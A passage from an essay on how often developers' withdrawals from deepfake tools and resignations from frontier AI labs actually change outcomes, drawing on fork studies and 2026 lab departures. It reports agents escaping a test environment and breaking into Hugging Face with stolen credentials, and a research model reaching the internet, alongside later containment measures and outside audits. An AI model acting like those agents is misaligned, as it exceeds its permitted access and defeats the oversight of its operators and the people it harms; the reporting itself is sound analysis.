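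Projects were 1.58 times as likely to remove an abandoned package at any given time if its maintainer had announced that it was no longer maintained. This is the closest thing to a measurement of how withdrawal works as a signal, although the notices concerned maintenance, not ethics. People remove abandoned packages mainly because they fear security holes and breakdowns, which would matter less to someone making abusive images on their own computer. Still, the result suggests that the owners of the face datasets gave up some influence over users by explaining so little.

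### Why people fork a project

Most forks do not compete with the original project. GitHub had 47 million forks in June 2019, and people had made most of the active ones to prepare changes for the original. In *How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?*, Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner (2020) looked for "hard forks", which develop the code separately. Their program searched for signs such as a new name, at least 100 changes of the fork's own or more than a year of activity, then discarded forks with fewer than three stars. It identified 15,306 hard forks. The researchers checked 300 by hand and judged that about 95% were hard forks.

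Only 1,052 of these forks (7%) began after the original project had become inactive. Of those, 632 (60%) stayed active for more than six months. That is a high success rate, but it excludes forks with fewer than three stars. It also doesn't show how many inactive projects attract a fork, because Zhou and colleagues started from the forks.

The other 93% split off while the original was still active. Of all the hard forks, 48% outlived an original that had been active at the split, while 44% faded. The researchers interviewed 18 maintainers, and more than half said they had first made a fork to contribute to the original. They began developing their forks separately when the original's maintainer ignored or rejected their changes.

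A maintainer who stays and refuses a harmful feature can also cause a fork. The developer of roop-unleashed began his "uncensored" version while s0md3v was still running roop. It would therefore be wrong to judge what a maintainer gave up by leaving as if everyone would otherwise have kept using the official version.

### When a leading scientist dies

Maintainers often leave because they have lost interest or changed jobs, and the project may already be fading by then, so it is hard to tell what their departure caused. Deaths, especially sudden ones, are better evidence of a departure's effect because their timing has little to do with the state of the project.

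Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They used an algorithm that grouped papers by subject, mainly from their keywords, titles and summaries, to define 3,076 small fields in which these scientists had worked. They compared these fields with 31,142 similar ones in which a comparable scientist had not died. Before the deaths, the number of papers followed the same trend in both groups.

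After a death, the star's former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the field than the comparison predicted, while everyone else published 8.6% more. The co-authors had written only about 11% of the papers, so the smaller percentage outweighed the larger one:

0.11 × (−20.7%) + 0.89 × 8.6% ≈ +5%

The direct estimate for the whole field was a 5.2% increase, too imprecise to rule out no change. The outsiders' extra papers took five years to fully make up for the co-authors' missing ones. Grants followed the same pattern.

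Most of the growth came from scientists who had previously worked in other fields. They drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Outsiders were apparently reluctant to challenge a leading figure and entered the field when that figure was gone. The stars do not seem to have kept them out by controlling money or journals, but fewer newcomers entered where the star's close collaborators could still influence funding or publication.

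For a dual-use project, who does the work may matter more than how much gets done. A departing creator's colleagues probably share more of the creator's scruples than strangers do. If those colleagues then contribute less and strangers contribute more, safeguards can weaken even though output stays the same. This is only an inference, because the study did not measure scruples.

The 5.2% also can't serve as a replacement share, because the count excludes the star's own papers, both before and after the death. A living researcher who quits can also campaign, advise others or return, as Redmon did. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields such as particle physics, where a few large teams control very expensive equipment. Frontier AI labs also fit that description.

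### What makes replacement likely

Existing copies matter most for models and datasets, because these keep working with little maintenance. Someone who re-uploads Stable Diffusion 1.5 only has to leave the file online, without the ongoing repairs that taking over a program requires.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* followed links to models that users of a 4chan board had shared in early 2026. Publishers had labelled 1,451 of these models as sexual. Nearly all were on one archive site that collects models removed elsewhere, and 63% of the models there had been deleted from their original host at least once. The paper concludes that hosting sites should concentrate on stopping harmful models before publication.

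Archived copies become less important as the technology improves. Many of the archived models are made to reproduce one particular person, usually a female celebrity, but newer video generators can animate a single photograph of anyone. In the same study, videos made up 34% of the fake sexual material, and about 60% of those videos showed people who were not celebrities. Deleting every model of a named person would not help these victims.

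A project that requires scarce skill, data or computing power takes longer to replace only if its owner acts before release. OpenAI gained about six months with GPT-2 and about two years with the far costlier GPT-3. Volunteers still have not fully matched the face-swapping models that InsightFace never published.

Where training is expensive, a few developers supply almost everyone. For *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), Kamachee, Casper and colleagues searched Civitai and a site that archives its models for adaptations of ten families of open video generators. Alibaba's Wan 2.x family accounted for 62% of the sexual adaptations, and the runner-up for 16%. If Alibaba had kept Wan private, people would have had to settle for the runner-up or wait for something better. A volunteer who stops improving a face-swapping program has much less influence, because many others can do the same work.

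Strong demand attracts successors, since the people who rescue projects are often their users. But a project can also die because its users have somewhere better to go. *Designing Abandabot*, based on interviews with 22 maintainers, identified four things that determine how much an abandoned package matters to those who rely on it:

- how deeply they have built it into their own software
- whether there are alternatives
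- how important its function is
- outside pressures

Good alternatives reduce the need for anyone to revive the project, but they also let misuse continue. The absence of a revival is therefore weak evidence that the withdrawal reduced harm. If a face-swapping program disappears because everyone has moved to a better one, the maintainer's departure hasn't protected anyone.

The safeguards of the person leaving affect how much harm a replacement does more than how likely a replacement is. In most of the ten cases the safeguards were weak or absent, so little restraint was lost. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024) describes a much worse example from software security, in which an attacker spent two years winning a maintainer's trust, took over the project and inserted a backdoor that let outsiders run code on other people's computers. A maintainer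 who is tired of a project has reason to be wary of the first volunteer who offers to take it. The review recommends groups of volunteers who look after abandoned packages, which would give maintainers a safer choice.

A safer substitute helps only if people want it. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, three months after the first version, having filtered pornography out of the training data. It left the old models in circulation. Kamachee and colleagues later counted the adaptations on Civitai that were tagged as sexual:

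| Model | Sexual adaptations | Sexual adaptations per ordinary one |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 |

The first column overstates the filter's success, because the filtered model was unpopular for other purposes too. Dividing the first column by the second gives only about 900 ordinary adaptations for version 2.x, compared with about 76,000 for version 1.x. Filtering probably made sexual images harder to produce, since their share also fell. But people who wanted them kept using the old version, and Stability AI seems to have dropped the strict filtering for SDXL in 2023.

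LAION's cleaned dataset had better prospects, because most researchers had no use for the illegal links it left out.

Outside rules can reach people who would never choose the safer option, as GitHub's did with ReActor's developer, but their effect depends on enforcement. The models that users moved to Hugging Face after Civitai's ban also broke Hugging Face's rules, but Kamachee and colleagues cite reporting that some stayed up for almost five months despite repeated removal requests.

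### The withdrawals that nobody recorded

We know about all ten cases because journalists, researchers or angry users paid attention to them. This probably makes replacement look more common than it is, because a popular project has many users who can copy it, while a tool with 30 users may disappear without anyone noticing. A developer who sees the danger early and never publishes leaves even less evidence.

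Earlier research on forks had the same problem. Zhou and colleagues describe other researchers' study of 220 forked projects, most of them well known because they were found through Wikipedia. Both the original and the fork survived in 44% of those cases, compared with about 9% in the much larger GitHub sample. The projects' fame probably explains much of the gap, though different definitions and changes in how people use forks may explain some of it.

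Counts of deleted models are biased in the same direction. The 4chan study included only links that still worked, so its 1,451 models exclude any that disappeared permanently. The 63% figure shows that many of the surviving models had survived a deletion, but it doesn't measure how often deleted models survive. Similarly, *MALTA* (2026) cites a survey in which developers' two most common reasons for archiving a project were that alternatives had superseded it and that it had evolved into a successor. A study of only archived projects would therefore find many successors.

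Even for important software, it can be hard to tell whether a project is dead. *weekend at bernies* (2026), a blog post about 5,874 critical code repositories, classed 49% as active, 20% as dormant and 12% as dead. The remaining 19% were unknown because nobody had recently reported a problem or proposed a change that would have shown whether a maintainer was still there.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose creators withdraw 100 projects, ten of them famous. Nine of the famous projects find successors, as do 24 of the other 90. The true replacement rate is 33%, but someone who follows only the famous cases would put it at 90%. The famous projects probably account for most of the harm, though. If they cause 95% of the misuse, spread evenly among them, then about 87% of all misuse comes from projects that find a successor, which is close to the 90% that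 the famous cases suggest.

Other gaps in the record make withdrawal look more effective than it is. Successors can be as hard to find as projects that ended quietly, because people keep copies on their own computers, share them in private chat groups or continue the work under another name. Zhou and colleagues could detect only forks that GitHub had linked to the original. Protests that succeed also get more attention than those that fail. Chef's reversal made the news, but the press rarely covers a programmer who deletes a package in protest and gets no reply.

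The 27% and 41% recovery rates in the large studies of abandoned software probably also understate how often others take over when a maintainer withdraws over misuse, as with roop. Maintainers who lose interest often leave projects that few people still want, but those who leave over misuse have usually learned of it because many people are using the tool.

A better study would begin with every project whose owner cites misuse when leaving, including obscure ones, and follow each for several years. GitHub shows when an owner archived a project, but the reasons would be harder to find, since owners may never have written them down or, as with roop, may have shortened them later.

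## What followed when people left frontier AI labs over safety

Frontier AI labs keep their code and weights private, so outsiders cannot check what a departure changed, as they can with an open project. The labs also seldom announce who replaces the people who leave. Most of the evidence comes from statements by those who left, the companies' replies and news reports. It shows which company rules and political proposals followed an exit, but rarely whether the exit caused them.

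### Anthropic, a rival founded by leavers

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left in December 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several other former colleagues. These colleagues included Jack Clark, who had tried to talk Connor Leahy out of publishing his copy of GPT-2, and people who had built GPT-3. The founders thought that a lab more concerned with safety needed to be at the frontier, where it could study the most capable models and set standards that its competitors would have to match. Amodei calls this a "race to the top".

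The best evidence for his view is the spread of written safety frameworks. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards as models became more dangerous and committed the company to pause if the safeguards were not ready. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But the British government was also an influence, because it had asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

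In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to halt development if it failed to control its models' risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). The company argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry.

Critics say that Anthropic sped up the race by adding another well-funded competitor. Anthropic did not start the competition over chatbots. By its own account, it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but kept it for safety research. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic has competed hard since then. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that by September 2026 the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

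Founding a rival is an unusual kind of withdrawal, because the founders go on doing similar work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten researchers leave a lab to start a company and the lab refills eight of their posts. Eighteen people now do this kind of work, up from ten. A high replacement share usually means that leaving achieves little, but when the leavers found a rival, it increases the number of people doing the work.

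Anthropic also let people who later left companies they distrusted keep working on frontier AI. Several OpenAI safety researchers moved there in 2024, and so did Jacob Coxon in 2026, because he considered it more cautious.

Anthropic probably raised the industry's written standards and probably also intensified the competition. Which effect was larger depends on how fast OpenAI, Google and the Chinese labs would have moved without it, and nobody can observe that.

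### The OpenAI departures of 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that July. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month that the team had never received the promised 20%.

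OpenAI dissolved the team within days and spread its members across other research groups. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took over as scientific lead of the company's alignment work, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. He left for Anthropic less than three months later. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI's governance team that spring, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of staff working on the long-term safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. This is a critic's estimate, but few other figures are available for the size of any lab's safety team.

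The 14 exits reduced the number of people doing safety research inside OpenAI, though Leike and some others continued it at Anthropic. For a safety researcher, the first term of the accounting formula may be negative, because the work was meant to reduce harm. If so, a high replacement share is good, because it means someone else continues the work.

OpenAI did find new safety staff. In July 2025, Tomek Korbak was still working at Britain's AI Security Institute and Mikita Balesni at the evaluation company Apollo Research. Both then joined OpenAI, which dismissed them and a third safety researcher in 2026. They brought expertise in monitoring AI systems, but new recruits cannot immediately replace the authority of a co-founder like Sutskever.

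Kokotajlo's exit had a clearer effect on company policy. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox revealed the terms. The chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. By 23 May OpenAI was telling former employees that it was releasing most of them from the agreement and would not take their shares, and Kokotajlo kept his.

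Within a week, OpenAI changed the specific clause that Vox had exposed, which is good evidence that the exposure led to the change. OpenAI also gave up little, because it said it had never taken anyone's vested shares, and it did not have to delay a model or spend more on safety.

The change made it easier for others to speak. On 4 June, 13 current and former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked the labs to drop non-disparagement agreements that covered AI risks, set up anonymous ways to report concerns and promise not to retaliate. In July Anthropic said that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement with the company was free to say so and to raise safety concerns.

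Some legal protection followed in September 2025, when California's governor signed SB 53, which protects certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. Kokotajlo and another former OpenAI researcher, William Saunders, had publicly supported SB 1047, an earlier bill with whistleblower protections that the governor vetoed in 2024. They were two of many supporters, so the law can't be credited to them, but they could describe from experience how a lab had discouraged criticism.

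### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Unlike Leike, who had left a safety team, Coxon was withdrawing from work that makes models more capable.

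Revkin (2026) reproduced the thread in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*. Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was "acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself. He thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He called for coordination, possibly including a temporary ban on making models more capable, and asked researchers at the labs whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

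Coxon gave up a financial opportunity by leaving Anthropic. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon had been there for four months and that employees' shares begin to vest after six, so he left with none. He kept his shares in OpenAI, which he was publicly criticising. A financial motive is therefore unlikely.

His accusation was also narrower than the headlines suggested. He told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He feared it would later, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in its oversight. His thread is better evidence of what people at the labs believe than of any particular misconduct.

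There is no sign that his exit delayed a model. He was a recent recruit to a large technical project, and neither Anthropic nor the press has reported a setback or named a successor. On the day he resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. His exit probably had very little direct effect on the pace of development, so any larger effect had to come from the reaction to what he wrote.

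### Hubinger, who stayed

Within hours Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and he personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one. He considered the risk from current models low.

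Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried. According to Nolan, Marks said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

The 10% figure was not new. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction or a similar disaster, or 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. These numbers are personal judgements, and no experiment supports them. Hubinger's statement mattered because he was responsible for part of the solution and still worked for the company.

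It also seems to have helped Coxon's message spread. paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, a post on a personal blog, compared the number of views for three resignation announcements:

| Resignation | Date | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | About 6 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | 169 million after five days |

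The blogger attributes the difference to the senior staff who publicly agreed with Coxon. That is plausible, but AI systems had also carried out real hacks over the summer, and Anthropic was preparing its share sale. The Wall Street Journal also published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his thread, which suggests he had planned the announcement with the press. Three cases are too few to separate these causes. Many of the people who saw the post may also have dismissed it.

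Anthropic's management accepted Coxon's warning but not his remedy. According to paddo, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". A day earlier, Amodei had published an essay in favour of pacing AI development, but wrote that this did not mean "halting model training or technical progress", which the coordination Coxon had asked for might include.

Hubinger's reply shows that an employee can warn the public without resigning. He said publicly that Anthropic had no adequate plan, and he kept his influence over its research. However, he was responding to a thread that already had people's attention, and he might not have written anything so blunt that evening if Coxon had stayed. The warning came from both of them, so the resignation should not get all the credit.

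### The response in Congress

Three days after the thread, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action, most of them Democrats, according to Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Their proposals varied widely:

- Ted Lieu, a House Democrat, promoted his bipartisan bill to require a "kill switch" that a person could use to stop an AI system.
- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.
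- Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan committee on AI.
- Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, called for a special session of Congress.

Several of these ideas predated the thread, and Coxon mainly brought their sponsors an audience. Lieu had already introduced his bill and privately suggested a committee to his party's leaders. According to paddo, Sanders was already drafting his bill.

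The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the thread with a larger effect, reporting that senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune had jointly sponsored a bill that would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block models that create a catastrophic risk. Such an alliance would be remarkable, since Cruz had spent the previous year trying to stop states from regulating AI. Solender's survey of the proposals, published a day earlier, does not mention the bill, and the report needs confirmation before the bill is counted as an effect of the resignation.

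Republican leaders, however, who controlled both chambers and their timetables, gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent. The House had four working days left before the November election, and its Speaker planned to use some of them for a narrow bill on data centres. Many Democrats spoke of acting in 2027 if they won a majority. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who made extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility.

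Two months later, in November, Coxon told an audience of about 200 at Stanford that he felt he was "still shouting into the wind" (Grayson, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*). He wanted governments to limit AI training to 5% of computing power, with an international body monitoring the chips. He thought organising nationally was more effective than protesting against companies. His resignation had brought his concerns to a very large public, but no national government had adopted the limit he proposed.

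### Joe Benton moves to an evaluator

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's thread, so he was not following Coxon's example. He was moving to METR, an independent non-profit that assesses the risks of AI companies' systems. He had planned to explain his decision later, but Coxon's resignation prompted him to publish *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that week.

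Benton thinks competition makes every frontier company, not just Anthropic, invest too little in safety, because falling behind would hurt them too much. OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had done worse things than Anthropic's, but he attributed that partly to luck. He described former colleagues who felt trapped because they might take part in enormous harm if they continued, but "less conscientious people" would take their place if they stopped.

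Benton thinks that even holding progress at its present speed could be a win, and that the technology needed to do so can be built. Companies would also need legal protection, since an agreement to slow down together might break antitrust law. But he doubts that voters and politicians will demand restraint while a lab could lose control of a system without anyone outside knowing. He therefore wants stricter reporting of accidents and near-misses, minimum standards for safety frameworks, and outside checks that companies meet those standards. At METR he hopes to show that such checks are possible.

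In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. METR, which OpenAI brought in to investigate, published a detailed report in late August. Without an outside investigator, the public would have had to rely on OpenAI's own account of its failure.

Leaving a lab for an outside evaluator loses less than quitting the field. Benton takes his knowledge of how a lab works to an organisation that examines labs, and a skilled evaluator may be harder to replace than one more member of a large safety team. But he no longer has a say in Anthropic's internal decisions, and METR cannot order a company to change anything. METR also depends on companies to give it access and on their staff to explain what happened. There is no public record yet of who replaced Benton at Anthropic or what difference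 he has made at METR.

### David Robinson and the safety reports

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, announced in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026 that he had resigned after three and a half years. He argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next with too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

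Robinson objected to iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. The staged release of GPT-2 was an early and cautious form of it. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026), Robinson wrote that the approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted rigour closer to that of a nuclear plant. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

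He also described himself as one of the longest-serving people at the company, after three and a half years there. If that is a long time at OpenAI, the company must be used to hiring, which suggests it could fill his post quickly. His memory of earlier launches, and of the problems that came up before them, would be harder to replace.

His exit could have reduced restraint at OpenAI if he had insisted on disclosures that his successor drops. Outsiders can check this better than most effects of a departure because OpenAI publishes its launch reports. They could compare the 12 reports he led with later ones to see whether OpenAI still describes failed tests, unresolved risks and outside evaluators' work in as much detail. The loss of a whole category of test would deserve an explanation, though a shorter report would not prove that the company had become less careful.

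### Three researchers dismissed

The Wall Street Journal revealed on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang. This was not a withdrawal, because the company made the decision. It is relevant to the resignations only because it also removed safety staff and may have influenced what their colleagues were willing to say.

OpenAI said on 9 October that the three had committed a "breach of trust" and that an investigation had found they violated its policies on sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). A spokesperson described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three allegedly mishandled.

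The researchers had denied wrongdoing the day before, in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees. Each of them gave a different account of the background, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) and ABC News report:

- Korbak said he was told that the reason was how he had communicated with METR about the Hugging Face incident, and that talking to METR was his job.
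- Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang said OpenAI told her it was because she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and when she opened a sensitive message by mistake she told the executive within minutes.

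All three also denied leaking information to the press about OpenAI's newest models. No outside body seems to have examined the evidence, so we can't tell whose version is right. A company that holds dangerous technology needs rules on confidential information, and someone who raises safety concerns can still break them. But OpenAI's refusal to give details makes it hard for remaining employees to know which conversations are allowed.

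That uncertainty could do harm even if the dismissals were justified. The researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to work in ways that had been normal a week earlier. If staff now hesitate to speak to METR, an evaluator like Benton will learn less. OpenAI denied any retaliation in an internal memo on the firings, and it agreed with the letter's requests to place outside safety auditors inside the company and to ensure its models can still be monitored. It had already promised to bring in auditors, so the letter mainly gave the public a reason to check whether it does.

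### The resignations and the pauses

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. The order of events suggests that the people who had left played a smaller part in this than one might assume.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI reveals the break-in at Hugging Face |
| Late July | Over 1,300 lab employees call for tools to slow AI development |
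| August | OpenAI halts training for two weeks |
| Late August | METR publishes its report, and Benton leaves Anthropic |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 17 September | PBS reports that OpenAI has found six more cases of worrying behaviour by its models |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation again |
| 3 October | Robinson announces his resignation |

Of the 2026 exits from OpenAI and Anthropic described here, only Sharma's, in February, came before the August pause. The second pause began 12 days after Coxon's thread, but OpenAI attributed it in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) to a research model gaining limited access to the internet. The changes that followed fit that explanation. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, has its strongest models continually test the containment, and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds.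 These measures do not include the government action or coordinated slowdown that Coxon had asked for.

The August pause also gives a rough idea of what OpenAI would have done without Coxon. OpenAI stopped for two weeks then after a serious incident, when no viral resignation was in the news, and its second pause was slightly shorter. Publicity may still have made managers quicker to act or more willing to announce the second pause, particularly after PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns* (2026) put the six new cases and an interview with Coxon in the same broadcast. But the containment failure is enough to explain the second pause, and nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI would have carried on without the publicity.

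Employees who stayed may have had more influence than those who left. Nolan describes the summer's pauses as partly a response to the growing concern that produced the July letter. Senior researchers and Amodei himself signed the letter, and far more people signed it than resigned, as with the Project Maven petition at Google. Coxon told the Stanford audience that the labs give "lip service" to slowing down because they fear a "mass exodus" of employees. If he is right, the labs worry less about losing any one researcher than about how many might follow. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have published how many safety staff have left or how many replacements it has hired.

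## The case for leaving a frontier lab and the case for staying

On 8 October 2026, five days after David Robinson announced that he had left OpenAI, Yoshua Bengio asked other safety-minded researchers to leave the frontier labs. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research on deep learning helped make today's models possible, addressed his essay to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. Others think such people do more good by staying. The two sides disagree less about how dangerous AI is than about who would replace those who leave and whether one careful lab can make a dangerous race safer.

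### Bengio's appeal

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) argues that the companies' safety work is not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of shipping the next model. He doubts that governments will regulate AI in time, even though the companies are asking them to. He also rejects the argument that a lab has to continue because China or an American rival would otherwise win the race. He thinks no country or company is prepared to safely build the AI they are racing to develop, so it would not solve the problem if one of them took the lead.

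He also argues that people outside the labs need help. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to it in October 2026. He writes that LawZero and similar groups lack time and "people like you".

Bengio is therefore recruiting, which gives him an interest in the answer. His claim may still be right, since an organisation that has just received a lot of money often struggles to find people to hire. But a safer design helps only if others adopt it. When Stability AI released a filtered image generator, people who wanted sexual images kept using the old one, and AI companies could ignore LawZero's design in the same way.

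Bengio concedes there are real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have "vastly more information and resources than the public does". He does not weigh this advantage against the benefits of leaving. The advantage may be large, because someone who leaves stops learning about new models and may have to keep quiet about the old ones.

He also admits that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. This is a good reason for lab employees to distrust their own arguments for staying, but it doesn't show that those arguments are wrong. Someone who has given up a career and a fortune to leave also has a motive to believe that leaving was worth it.

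### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to operate computers, and later led an internal research infrastructure team. About three months after quitting, he published his reasons in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), which describes how good intentions can feed a race.

Anthropic's employees believe that their company is more likely than its competitors to do good, so keeping it ahead seems altruistic. A safety measure that might make Anthropic lose its lead then needs a very strong justification. The belief also gives the company a reason to think badly of its competitors, because if OpenAI were just as careful, Anthropic would have less excuse for racing against it. That distrust makes an agreement to slow down harder to reach, and without an agreement the race continues.

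Zarkesh thinks this explains how Anthropic's strategy changed. The company was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities at all. It then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see faster progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. Jacob Coxon similarly told Mills that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. But both men had left, and colleagues who found the distrust reasonable are more likely to have stayed.

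Zarkesh credits Anthropic with making some sacrifices. It let outside evaluators work inside the company, delayed its next big training run, and moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. He still finds it hard to justify the company's overall effect on the world.

But he does not ask his former colleagues to resign. He thinks Anthropic is in an extraordinary position to influence how AI develops if its staff will question their beliefs about competitors, and only people who work there can do that from inside. His letter therefore supports Bengio's account of the problem more than Bengio's remedy.

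Zarkesh also describes an opportunity to test those beliefs. OpenAI recently published its models' perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. Labs normally guard these figures because they reveal how fast a company is progressing, and OpenAI had no assurance that anyone else would follow. Zarkesh calls this an olive branch, since labs could use such figures to agree on a pace. He accepts that OpenAI may prefer this measure because it suits the company, and that perplexity is only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do. But every other measure will also favour somebody, so a lab that waits for a neutral one may never agree to anything.

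### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained why he was leaving a grant-making organisation for a frontier lab. At Anthropic, he would help design the character of its model, Claude, and the document that sets out how Claude should behave.

Carlsmith begins with the things a frontier company can do better than outsiders. It can study the most capable models and share the results, demonstrate dangerous behaviour, set an example for the industry, and speak with authority when it asks for regulation or a pause. He thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do these things and that their value outweighed the harm of its contribution to the race. He felt worse about the world when he imagined it without Anthropic, though he noted that a fair comparison must include what its staff would do instead.

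Carlsmith thinks the case for a job depends on the role as well as the employer. An employee should expect to strengthen whatever the organisation is already doing, so working for a harmful company does harm by default, but a particular job can still do the opposite. He knows safety researchers at places he considers much worse than Anthropic, and he thinks they are right to be there.

Some people who want to restrain AI development think it is best to do so from outside the labs, because the companies have strong incentives to resist. Carlsmith agrees that restraint is extremely important, but gives two reasons for not working on it exclusively. A pause gives people time for safety research, which somebody still has to do. And a lab that shares evidence of danger or supports regulation makes restraint more likely.

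He grants doubts so serious that one reader thought the essay made a full case for not taking the job. He puts the chance that this technology will destroy humanity's future in double digits. He thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser world would not let any of them try. In his view, the only viable justification for trying is that someone else will do it otherwise, and he warns that people can also use this as an excuse to "be part of the action".

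He also worried that the job would change what he said and thought. Before joining, he and Anthropic agreed that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there. He would see losing the freedom to write as a strong reason to leave. He planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed with his colleagues, and to arrange his finances so that he could afford to quit or to have his Anthropic shares lose value. These precautions help, but he admitted that some risk would remain.

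Carlsmith was wary of any argument that relied on Anthropic doing the right thing at a crippling cost to its business, and he noted that a company can revise its voluntary safety policies. Three months later, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause. The delayed training run that Zarkesh describes is evidence on the other side, because delay sets a company back in a race. Together, the two decisions suggest that Anthropic will accept some disadvantage for the sake of safety but does not want to be bound in advance.

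### What a careful lab's lead is worth

Carlsmith's case for joining, like the case for staying, is much stronger if having the most careful lab ahead helps. People argued over this in November 2026 when debating SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". SURA covers both companies that stop without waiting for others and employees who resign at once and tell the public why. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote a widely discussed post against SURA.

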